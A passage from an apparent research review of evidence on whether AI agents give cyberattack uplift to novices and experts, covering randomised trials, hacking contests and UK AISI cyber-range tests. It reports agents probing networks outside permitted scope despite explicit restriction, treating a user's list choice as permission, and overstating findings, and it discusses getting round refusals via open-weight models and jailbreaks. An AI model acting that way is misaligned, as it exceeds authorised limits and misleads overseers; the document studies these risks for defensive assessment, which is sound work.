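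Aguirre and colleagues treat persistence as a danger in itself. They advise companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily because AI keeps them going, and to continue fixing known flaws. They also want future studies to concentrate on bottleneck tasks. Their own result supports this, since AI helped most with the early questions but something later in the harder chains still stopped people.

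### Refusals and the control group

Models refused to answer at least one query from half of the participants with AI. Of those participants, 40 percent needed three or more follow-up messages. According to Aguirre and colleagues, this made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured what people can do with commercial models whose safeguards are on. That is the right test for a beginner with an ordinary account, but it may underestimate how much the same models could help someone who gets around the safeguards. An attacker could also download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, though that model would be weaker. Participants in Meta's study had an unmoderated model and still showed no significant gain, so refusals were not the only obstacle in 2024. The RAND figures do not show how much larger the uplift would have been without safeguards.

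Experiments of this kind can also underestimate uplift if the control group gets help from AI, because that help narrows the gap between the groups. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI in their results and that much online text comes from AI. Control participants may also use a chatbot at home between sessions. Some researchers try to prevent this by limiting the control group to online material from 2023, but that makes the comparison out of date, because the realistic alternative to a chatbot for a would-be attacker today is a search engine that already includes some AI.

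### What the trial cannot test

RAND's trial does not test whether AI has made skilled hackers more efficient, which would require experiments with professionals. RAND designed it for people below expert level, and even the technical participants almost all failed the harder chains, so their speed ratio of 1.4 is not evidence about skilled attackers.

The trial also provides little direct evidence about critical infrastructure. The three chains did not include industrial equipment, and the practice systems had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond. A novice who finished all three would have shown ability in ordinary hacking, but not the ability to disrupt a power station. Someone who could not finish one of RAND's harder chains might still manage to change a setting on an exposed water pump, so failure in the trial does not rule out attacks on easier targets.

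*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and participants, not about AI in general. RAND tested chatbots from 2025, and its participants had to carry out the chatbots' suggestions themselves. The result therefore helps in judging the common claim in 2025, when it was most popular, but is much weaker evidence about a novice who directs an agent in late 2026.

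### Whether AI narrows the gap in skill

Aguirre and colleagues connect the novices' larger estimated gains with "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers more than stronger ones. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, found a clearer example in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers and defenders both use this skill to look for flaws.

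Basque and colleagues had 24 novices and 24 experts each study two programs, one with AI and one without, and chose at random which program came with AI. Participants explained in writing how each program worked and how someone could extract a secret from it. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8, and the team divided each score by the minutes taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an increase of about 98 percent before rounding (p = 0.03). Experts showed no significant change.

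This measure combines speed with understanding. Novices can double their rate by reaching the same understanding in half the time, which would be efficiency uplift, or by understanding twice as much in the same time, which might be capability uplift. The 98 percent figure alone therefore does not show that novices could do anything new.

Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and they report this as the novices matching the experts. With 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference, as with RAND's insignificant results. The statistical evidence for the novices' gain is not especially strong either. Its p-value is 0.03, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect.

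The novices in that study averaged two years of experience in reverse engineering, and they read programs without breaking into anything. Many would count as technical participants in RAND's trial. The study therefore offers some evidence that AI narrows the gap between trained beginners and experts, but it cannot show how AI affects people with no training.

### One beginner over almost a year

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single student, one of the paper's two authors, as she learned to solve capture-the-flag challenges with an AI agent. She had never hacked anything and had taken only one university course in security, so she was a novice by the definition used here. But she had also spent about six years operating and engineering computer systems, which Schachner and Wachter acknowledge may explain how quickly she adapted.

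After practising on exercises from one competition, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, she attempted five challenges from a national competition in Austria and solved four. Schachner and Wachter compared her with 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges and answered a survey about them, but only 4 to 18 of them reported results for each challenge.

She took four hours to solve the challenge rated hardest, compared with a survey average of nearly eight, but seven hours to solve a beginner's challenge that averaged less than two. The agent could not operate one of the necessary tools properly, so she had to do a calculation by hand. Someone without her background might have got stuck there. She gave up on an encryption challenge after 20 attempts and 10 hours.

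She made more attempts than the survey average on all five challenges but spent less time on each. The agent seems to have let her try many ideas quickly, including many bad ones. In an exercise, a failed attempt only wastes time, but on a defended network each failure gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

The study cannot measure how much the agent helped the participant because it has no proper control. It compares her with other competitors, who reported their results from memory, and about 69 percent of them had some experience of using AI in their work. She had also practised for months, so her results reflect training as well as the agent's help.

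It is useful because it adds detail to RAND's finding about early gains. The student said that she had not known "how and where to start", and that hacking had seemed like something for an elite. The agent laid out possible approaches, suggested tools and divided problems into small steps, which made the work less overwhelming. By the end, she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks on her own.

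Schneier worries that AI gives people ability without skill, but this student also gained some skill. That makes it harder to count the attacks that AI made possible, because someone who has learned from an agent may later attack without one, and investigators would then find no sign of AI in the records of the attack.

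## Experiments and contests with experienced security testers

RAND's trial left out experts, so it did not test whether AI makes skilled hackers more efficient. Meta's 2024 study included 31 experts, who did no better with a chatbot than without one. An experiment with penetration testers that appeared in November 2026 provides much stronger evidence because its participants had an AI agent and a full working day.

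### Penetration testers with and without an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 40 people with penetration testing experience into 20 pairs, matched mainly on that experience. They randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other member could not use any language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network and was paid 1,000 yuan (about $150).

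Participants started with one network address and a list of the networks they were allowed to attack. They could reach an outward-facing zone directly, but they could reach the three internal zones, which were behind a firewall, only through a machine they had already broken into. As in a real engagement, the testers chose their own targets and wrote reports on the weaknesses they found, rather than searching for hidden text.

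The researchers checked each reported weakness against recordings and logs, and discarded duplicates and unsupported claims. Experts then rated the severity of the rest. A critical finding, such as complete control of a machine, was worth 8 points, a high-severity one 5, and lesser ones 1 to 3.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
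| Average number of high or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Average number of systems with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People with a finding on an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who acted outside the permitted networks | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both the higher score and more findings. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in 2,000 experiments. Yet the highest score, 158, came from someone without AI, and the highest score with AI was 135. Most people without AI found very little (their median score was 13), but a few did extremely well.

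The additional findings included high and critical ones, which account for 78 percent of the gap in average scores. But the number of lesser findings grew faster, from 1.5 to 5.9 per person, so high and critical findings made up a smaller share of the total with AI (61 percent) than without it (73 percent).

AI also helped more people get past the outward-facing machines. Thirteen did so with AI and 3 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if the two groups are treated as independent. In January 2024, the UK's cyber agency forecast that over the next two years AI would give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network. An agent seems to have helped a great deal on this one test network in late 2026.

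Among the testers who got in, those with AI had findings on 7.8 systems on average, compared with 8.0 for those without it. AI may still have helped at that stage, because the three who got in without it were probably among the strongest in their group, while the 13 who got in with it must have included more ordinary testers.

### What the people contributed

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent on the network without human direction. It produced 22 valid findings and scored 76, above the average for either group of people, but it never gained a foothold on an internal machine. It kept working on an application that gave it no way in, while 12 of the 13 AI-assisted testers who got inside did so through a different one. One of those testers had also started on the first application, but told the agent to switch when progress stalled.

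Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can get further than either alone. But their comparison with the agent rests on a single run, which failed to get inside, as did 7 of the 20 testers with AI. An agent that succeeded as often as those testers would still fail a single run about a third of the time.

The session records are better evidence that the testers' direction of the agents mattered. The 20 people with AI intervened a total of 1,131 times, and those who intervened more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70). When one tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, the tester asked for a broader search, and the agent then found a way into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. Of two people whose agents processed about the same amount of text, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened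 83 times and scored 135. Some of the correlation may arise because an attack that is going well gives the tester more decisions to make.

A survey that accompanied the experiment suggests this way of working is common. Of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 95 percent had used language models for it in the past year. More than half of users relied mainly on general coding agents, and only 9 percent on chatbots. About 87 percent of users said they still had to intervene, most often at key decisions. Even if AI could do all the technical work, 85 percent of respondents would keep a human involved, mainly to control risk.

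These percentages may not hold for testers in general, because nearly 96 percent of the responses came from mainland China and testers who use AI may have been more likely to answer a survey about it. Testers also have an interest in believing that they will still be needed, so the last figure is better evidence of their attitudes than of what AI can do.

### Mistakes and forbidden targets

The testers with AI made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted networks, and the testers without it made 8. Four people accounted for 87 percent of the 505, but the difference remains when Yu and colleagues leave them out. The agent was sometimes at fault. One tester explicitly restricted it to the permitted networks, but it probed others anyway. In another case, the agent suggested an excluded network, the tester chose that option from a list, and the agent treated the choice as permission.

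AI also gave the reviewers more to check, mostly because people using it submitted more findings, but also because their reports were somewhat less accurate. The reviewers rejected 25.5 percent of the 411 possible findings from people with AI, compared with about 19 percent of the 139 from people without it, of which about 112 were valid. One report gave the wrong machine as the source of stolen login details. In another case, the agent described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account.

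### Whether experience changes the gain

The experiment provides only limited evidence on whether the most experienced people gained more or less than the rest. Each group had three people with extensive experience of real-world testing, ten who had regularly worked independently, six with established hands-on experience and one with some project experience. Yu and colleagues do not report results by experience level, and most subgroups would be too small to compare.

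In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI did better on both score and findings. If the pairs matched people at the same level of experience, as the identical numbers in the two groups suggest, 13 pairs came from the top two levels. Even if the other two pairs were among those 13, the person with AI did better in at least 11 of them. So AI seems to have helped experienced testers, but we can't tell whether it helped them more than it helped the others.

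The reverse-engineering experiment by Basque and colleagues compared novices with experts, who averaged six years of experience, and only the novices clearly benefited from AI. Basque and colleagues class the effect size for novices, 0.38, as medium. If the figure is Cliff's delta, as that label implies, a randomly chosen novice with AI would outperform one without it about 69 percent of the time.

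Each of the two programs was about 450 lines long. One was a server that communicated in an encrypted format, and the other stored encrypted files. Participants could read the code but not run it. They used models such as GPT-4o to summarise functions, rename variables or look for flaws. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025.

With AI, the experts got through several standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but took at least three times as long on two pieces of custom code. Models can recognise standard algorithms quickly because these appear often in their training text. Custom code has to be worked out, and an expert may lose time checking a model's plausible but wrong explanation.

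Wrong suggestions about security flaws were particularly harmful. Three participants reported a nonexistent flaw that AI had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on that code. A summary by EURECOM, a French engineering school whose researchers took part in the study, makes the problem sound more common by attributing false leads in about 20 percent of sessions to AI. According to the paper, 20 of the 96 written solutions contained a misunderstanding, but people without AI wrote half of those.

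EURECOM compares the result with a trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with early-2025 AI tools. In both cases, checking and correcting AI output used up time that the tools had saved elsewhere. But the reverse-engineering experiment had only 24 experts, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

The models have also improved greatly since then. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to AI agents working alone. Agents based on GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best-performing people on each. The agents took about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Basque and colleagues had put the programs online, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Doria and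 colleagues also didn't measure how much these agents help an expert. But an expert can now give an agent the whole program instead of asking GPT-4o about a single function, so the older finding is a poor guide to the present.

### A contest among students

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examines why some people get more from AI than others. The researchers studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Participants could use an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 chat messages. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only three counted as experts, so the study is weak evidence about professionals.

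The highest scorers generally knew a lot about both security and AI. Of those who knew little about security but had experience with AI, 64 percent still reached medium or high scores. Among those with neither, 85 percent solved at most one challenge. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so their "AI experts" had some hacking practice by definition. The scores are therefore weak evidence that skill with AI can replace skill in security.

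Before the contest, most participants said they wanted to understand commands before running them, but the median time between a suggestion from the assistant and a message containing the result was 23 seconds. Participants rejected fewer than 1 percent of the suggested commands. Stronger participants added information the assistant lacked. For example, one high-scoring team told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Weaker participants often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then asked again when that failed.

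Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same challenges. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points without human help, which would have put it second among the human teams. Its developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, this time giving it occasional guidance, and solved two more. That raised the score to 5,700, which would have won the contest. In one case the agent kept trying to open a program that needed a screen, which its computer did not have, until a person told it to read the code instead. This shows how a little expertise can help a stuck agent, but the comparison favours the human-guided version because the agent did not get the same number of extra attempts alone.

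### Hack The Box's contest

The largest comparison comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and training. In November 2025 it held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams.

The company reported that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. Much of this gap comes from teams that solved nothing, which made up 54 percent of human teams but only 27 percent of AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27 percent of the challenges and human teams 16 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Across all teams, the rates were about 20 and 7 percent, a ratio of roughly 2.7. The company's figure is higher because it calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged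 the ratios. With that method, if 2 percent of AI teams and 0.5 percent of human teams solved a challenge, it would add a ratio of 4 to the average, even though very few teams solved it.

AI teams' advantage seems smaller among strong teams when measured by solve rate, but larger when measured by speed. The solve-rate ratio falls from 3.2 for all teams to 1.69 for the top 5 percent, while the speed advantage rises from 1.4 times to 4.1 times. Hack The Box reports in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 percent slower than their human counterparts because they often got stuck in unproductive loops.

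These results are compatible because the speed figures, like those in RAND's trial, include only those who succeeded. AI could therefore help weak teams solve more challenges even while making them look slower.

The falling ratio also does not show that the best teams gained less, because a lower ratio can go with a larger gain in percentage points. If the best human teams solved half of the challenges, for example, AI teams could solve at most twice as many, and a ratio of 1.69 would mean a gain of about 35 points. On the challenges rated easy, AI teams across the whole contest solved 20.1 percent and human teams 5.9 percent, which is a much higher ratio but a gain of only 14 points.

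The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The press release describes the speed advantage of elite teams as up to 4.1 times more "output", but solving a challenge four times faster does not mean solving four times as many. The elite figures may also rest on very few teams, since 5 percent of 120 teams is six.

### Who chose to use AI

NeuroGrid does not measure what AI would do for a typical team, because teams chose whether to use it. A team that enters with a working agent has already shown some technical skill and commitment, while many of the 958 human teams may have tried a challenge or two out of curiosity. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 156 AI teams and 1,337 human teams registered, and that 77 percent of the AI teams and 72 percent of the human teams went on to attempt something. Although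 these shares are similar, the groups may have differed much more in how hard they tried.

Skill and AI use were closely associated in Hack The Box's next contest, in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, though agents held only 2.7 percent of accounts and earned 4.6 percent of points. Strong teams may simply have adopted agents earlier, and Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* acknowledges that the association does not prove that agents improved performance.

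Some NeuroGrid teams were also closer to independent agents than to hackers with an assistant. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth and found 38 of 45 hidden texts. Its developer only started it, watched it and encouraged it to try something else when it gave up. If many entrants worked this way, the contest compared lightly supervised agents with people, which is a different question from how much AI improves a skilled person's work.

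Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training for people and tests for AI agents, and its report advises companies to invest in human skills and AI. This interest may have influenced which figures it emphasised, though it isn't evidence that the company invented the scores, and it did publish the human team's win. Its advice about training goes well beyond what a contest without random assignment can support.

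### Speed, breadth and quality

None of these studies timed experienced testers on a complete attack, so the size of any gain in speed is uncertain. Yu and colleagues' participants averaged 1.9 valid findings an hour with AI and 0.7 without it. At those rates, a tester with AI would match the other group's eight-hour total in about three hours, although findings rarely come at a steady rate.

The evidence that AI increases breadth is better, because the experiment assigned AI at random and people with it found weaknesses in more than twice as many systems as people without it. As a group, they also found more distinct weaknesses, 104 compared with 62. But people without AI found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI did, and 11 of these were of high or critical severity. Testers who use the same model may tend to overlook the same things.

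AI increased the number of both serious and minor findings. There is no sign that it improved their average quality, since a smaller share were serious and reviewers rejected slightly more.

These gains may go beyond efficiency. Without AI, 17 of the 20 testers failed to reach the internal network in eight hours. AI saved time for those who could have done it in a week, but any who never could have done it gained a new ability. The common claim that AI merely makes skilled hackers faster may therefore understate its effect on people in the middle of the skill range.

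### How far testers resemble criminals

Penetration testers and criminals use many of the same skills, and the agent in this experiment would be cheap for either. It cost roughly $7.50 per participant for the day, about 5 percent of what each earned. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that rarely refused to help with authorised testing, so safeguards interfered less than in RAND's trial. The result is therefore more relevant to criminals who have found a way around safeguards.

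A tester, however, has to document many weaknesses, while a criminal may need only one that leads to money or valuable data. Extra findings are worth less to the criminal, but better access to internal systems could be worth more. Criminals can also work for weeks and drop a difficult target for an easier one.

Straying outside the permitted networks is a serious failure for a tester, but a criminal isn't bound by those limits. Straying could still get a criminal caught, but the experiment did not measure this risk. The test network had a firewall that filtered web traffic, but Yu and colleagues don't mention any staff watching for intruders or trying to remove them. The targets were ordinary business systems such as databases and web applications, so even the testers who got furthest never had to work out how to control a pump or a power switch.

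## Tests of AI agents that do the hacking themselves

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, penetration testers spent much of their day redirecting an AI agent, which a novice would struggle to do. The user's skill matters less when an agent needs less redirecting. If an agent can complete an attack by itself, the user only has to state the goal, so a beginner should get much the same result as a professional.

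Tests without human participants can provide evidence about novices because they measure what an agent achieves when the user adds almost nothing. A real novice would still have to obtain the agent, set it up and choose a target.

### RAND's retest with agents

In the human trial by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work. RAND then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, both publicly available in April 2026. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and that model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. Their prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of security. They supervised the agent only lightly, to work around processes that had stopped responding.

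The retest did not measure uplift, since it did not compare people with and without the agent, but the capability uplift could be large. If novices could run the agent as the researchers did, they would go from almost never finishing the harder chains to finishing them routinely. Even a novice who took eight times as long as the researchers would finish each challenge within eight hours, the limit in the human trial.

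Sperisen and colleagues state that people without any security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. This is an inference, because RAND enrolled no novices in the retest. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and how to recognise it. A beginner might believe an agent's mistaken report of success, give up when a process hangs, or never get the software running. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing Claude Code may daunt some non-technical users, but they expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help. A randomised trial with beginners would test the inference directly.

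The models' safeguards did not prevent any of the solutions, although refusals had slowed people down in the human trial. But a model may refuse less often when the task is obviously an exercise than when it is an attack on a named company.

Sperisen and colleagues also think it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched real-world systems "very soon, if not now". Their reason is that Claude Code can write and run code that exploits a known flaw, so script kiddies no longer need other people's tools. The prediction is plausible for ordinary computers with known flaws, including those in a badly maintained utility office. RAND's challenges contained no industrial equipment, so they provide no support for extending the prediction to pumps or power switches.

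In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money, so at least one of RAND's recorded times may be lower than it would have been on a fresh system. An agent could do the same at a company that had only partly cleaned up after a break-in, and investigators would find it harder to work out who had done what.

### A small, weakly defended network

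The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests that are closer to a complete intrusion, using simulated networks called cyber ranges where an agent can safely try a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network with about 20 machines in four sections. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

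In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of the range. Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 was also one of the two models in RAND's retest, so an agent that could solve all of RAND's challenges still got only about halfway through taking over a small network.

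In a long attack, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it finishes. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that finished 30 percent of its attempts would pass each step about 96 percent of the time. Raising that to 99 percent would increase the completion rate to about 72 percent.

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs might get better results than AISI did.

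OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ten attempts each are too few to show which of the two models was better. Epoch AI, a research group, says that some early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. The version Anthropic gave to selected organisations was much stronger.

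AISI also uses shorter exercises that each test one skill, and estimates the length of the tasks models can complete by themselves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Tasks would become nearly three times as long in a year at the first rate, and nearly six times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

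### A hardened network with no planted weakness

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the range represents the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, the range does not simulate a power company's control systems.

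AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a route for the models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI left none in this one, to test whether a model could discover a route for itself.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 74 percent. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished; a technical fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped it.

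Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. In the terms this report applies to people, GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra was mainly more efficient than GPT-6 Astra.

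Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. This matters for novices because such work used to require an expert. Unlike the Astra models, the agent that ran alone in the study by Yu and colleagues never got past its first dead end.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI's results mainly concern the second ability, and they do not show that the models can break into a real power or water company.

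The two ranges differed in several ways that affect what the results mean.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | No |
| Security | Weak | Hardened, with automated controls |
| Staff watching for intruders | None | None |
| Starting point | Access to the network | More access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details |
| First reported success | 3 of 10 attempts | All 23 completed runs by the two Astra models |

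The extra access in Zero Energy came from a mistake in the setup. According to Thesis9, the models in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. They had no internet access during the test. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models move through a company's network than of how well they break into it from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

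The starting point especially matters for the claim about novices. In the penetration-testing experiment, most people without AI never got past the outward-facing machines. A novice whose agent was as good as GPT-6.2 Astra inside a network might still have trouble getting it into one. But criminals sell stolen login details, so a novice could start from inside without breaking in.

### Networks with nobody watching

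The main reason to be cautious about all these tests is that they had no active defenders. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview notes that its ranges at the time lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent could try hundreds of easily detected approaches until one worked. Zero Energy added automated controls, but nobody was there to notice the intruder, shut down an account or disconnect a machine. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that RAND's retest had the same weakness. They think researchers now need tests with active defenders, although these are much more complicated and expensive, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

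Working faster could by itself help an agent succeed more often on a defended network, unless the speed makes it easier to spot. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a security team has a 10 percent chance of catching an intruder in each hour. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape notice about 1 percent of the time. One that takes 15.4 hours would escape notice about 20 percent of the time, and one as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run about 57 percent.

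Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate rose from 85 percent with Sol to 100 percent with Astra on short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks. It barely changed on exercises in evading detection, from 51 to 52 percent. This fits Maschmeyer's view that models are weaker at deception than at other parts of an attack. But a success rate of about one in two still matters, particularly for someone who can try many targets.

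Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. AISI calls Zero Energy more secure than its earlier ranges, and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's models started inside the network. Neither result shows that GPT-6 Astra can defeat a well-defended organisation from outside.

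The objection is weaker for poorly protected targets. A small water company may have nobody monitoring its network at night, or at all, in which case an undefended range is a fairly realistic model of its office computers. AISI judged in April that Mythos Preview, once given network access, could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself.

Another objection is that many exercises contain planted weaknesses. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player exploits a planted weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Every such challenge has a solution, so an agent that keeps trying usually succeeds. A real system may have no weakness that the agent can find, even after a whole day of searching. Zero Energy largely answers this objection for one network, because AISI planted no route and the models found their own. But that network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud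 systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also gave the models less to search.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out the offsetting help AI can give defenders. A company could in principle pay $168 for an agent to attack the company's own network, then close the routes the agent found. This would work best for organisations with the staff to make the repairs. It would help less at a utility whose old control equipment is hard to update, and attackers can skip well-prepared companies and look for such a utility.

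### What stands between a novice and the best agents

A beginner can't simply repeat AISI's test, because AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. OpenAI tightened those safeguards for higher-risk requests before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals and still monitors their use.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of attempts to talk it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack needs many requests, so frequent refusals could stop a beginner quickly. But if one successful trick keeps working for a whole attack, a success rate of about one in twelve may be enough for a patient person. OpenAI tries to prevent this by monitoring across conversations and refusing more requests from users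 it considers high-risk. It also reports that Astra resists such tricks better than its predecessors did over long sequences of actions.

These measures probably hinder novices more than experienced criminals, who are more likely to know where to find a working trick or a stolen account. The difference shrinks when someone sells access, as the illegal resellers in Martin's November report do.

Developers can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April, giving it to selected technology companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* noted concerns at the time that the model would eventually reach attackers anyway.

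A rival model soon made the restriction less effective. On 13 May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable and generally available. The restriction may have held back more than this comparison implies, because Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview and Anthropic had limited the stronger one. The Schneier post also mentions a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well but needed more preparation from its user, which makes it more useful to an expert than to a novice.

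Restrictions by one company are also hard to sustain because any developer that builds a better coding agent is likely to build a better hacking agent too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

### How far behind open-weight models are

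None of these restrictions holds for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded. For a novice, the most important thing about these models is how long they take to catch up with restricted ones.

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short exercises it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, but on The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short exercises.

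Opus 4.6 was one of the models in RAND's retest, so people may already be able to match that result with a model that no company supervises. This is an inference from similar scores, because AISI did not use RAND's challenges. GLM-5.2's poorer result on the range suggests that it would have more trouble with a long attack.

Safeguards rarely interfered with AISI's tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get an answer. The cost of the models would also stop hardly anyone. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek was weaker than the others on The Last Ones.

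If the delay stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns against such predictions because it measured the delay against models from before the large jumps of April 2026, and open-weight developers may take longer to match those jumps. It describes the delay as a short period in which defenders can use the best models to prepare.

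Uren (2026) argued in the Seriously Risky Business newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos Preview moot. AISI's figures support his broader point that restrictions delay access without preventing it, but they don't show that the debate is moot. In June the best open-weight model was comparable to one released before Mythos Preview, and a delay of several months can be enough to fix many flaws. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* adds that most current AI systems, not only the most advanced, can carry out attacks automatically.

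### Whether the least capable gain most

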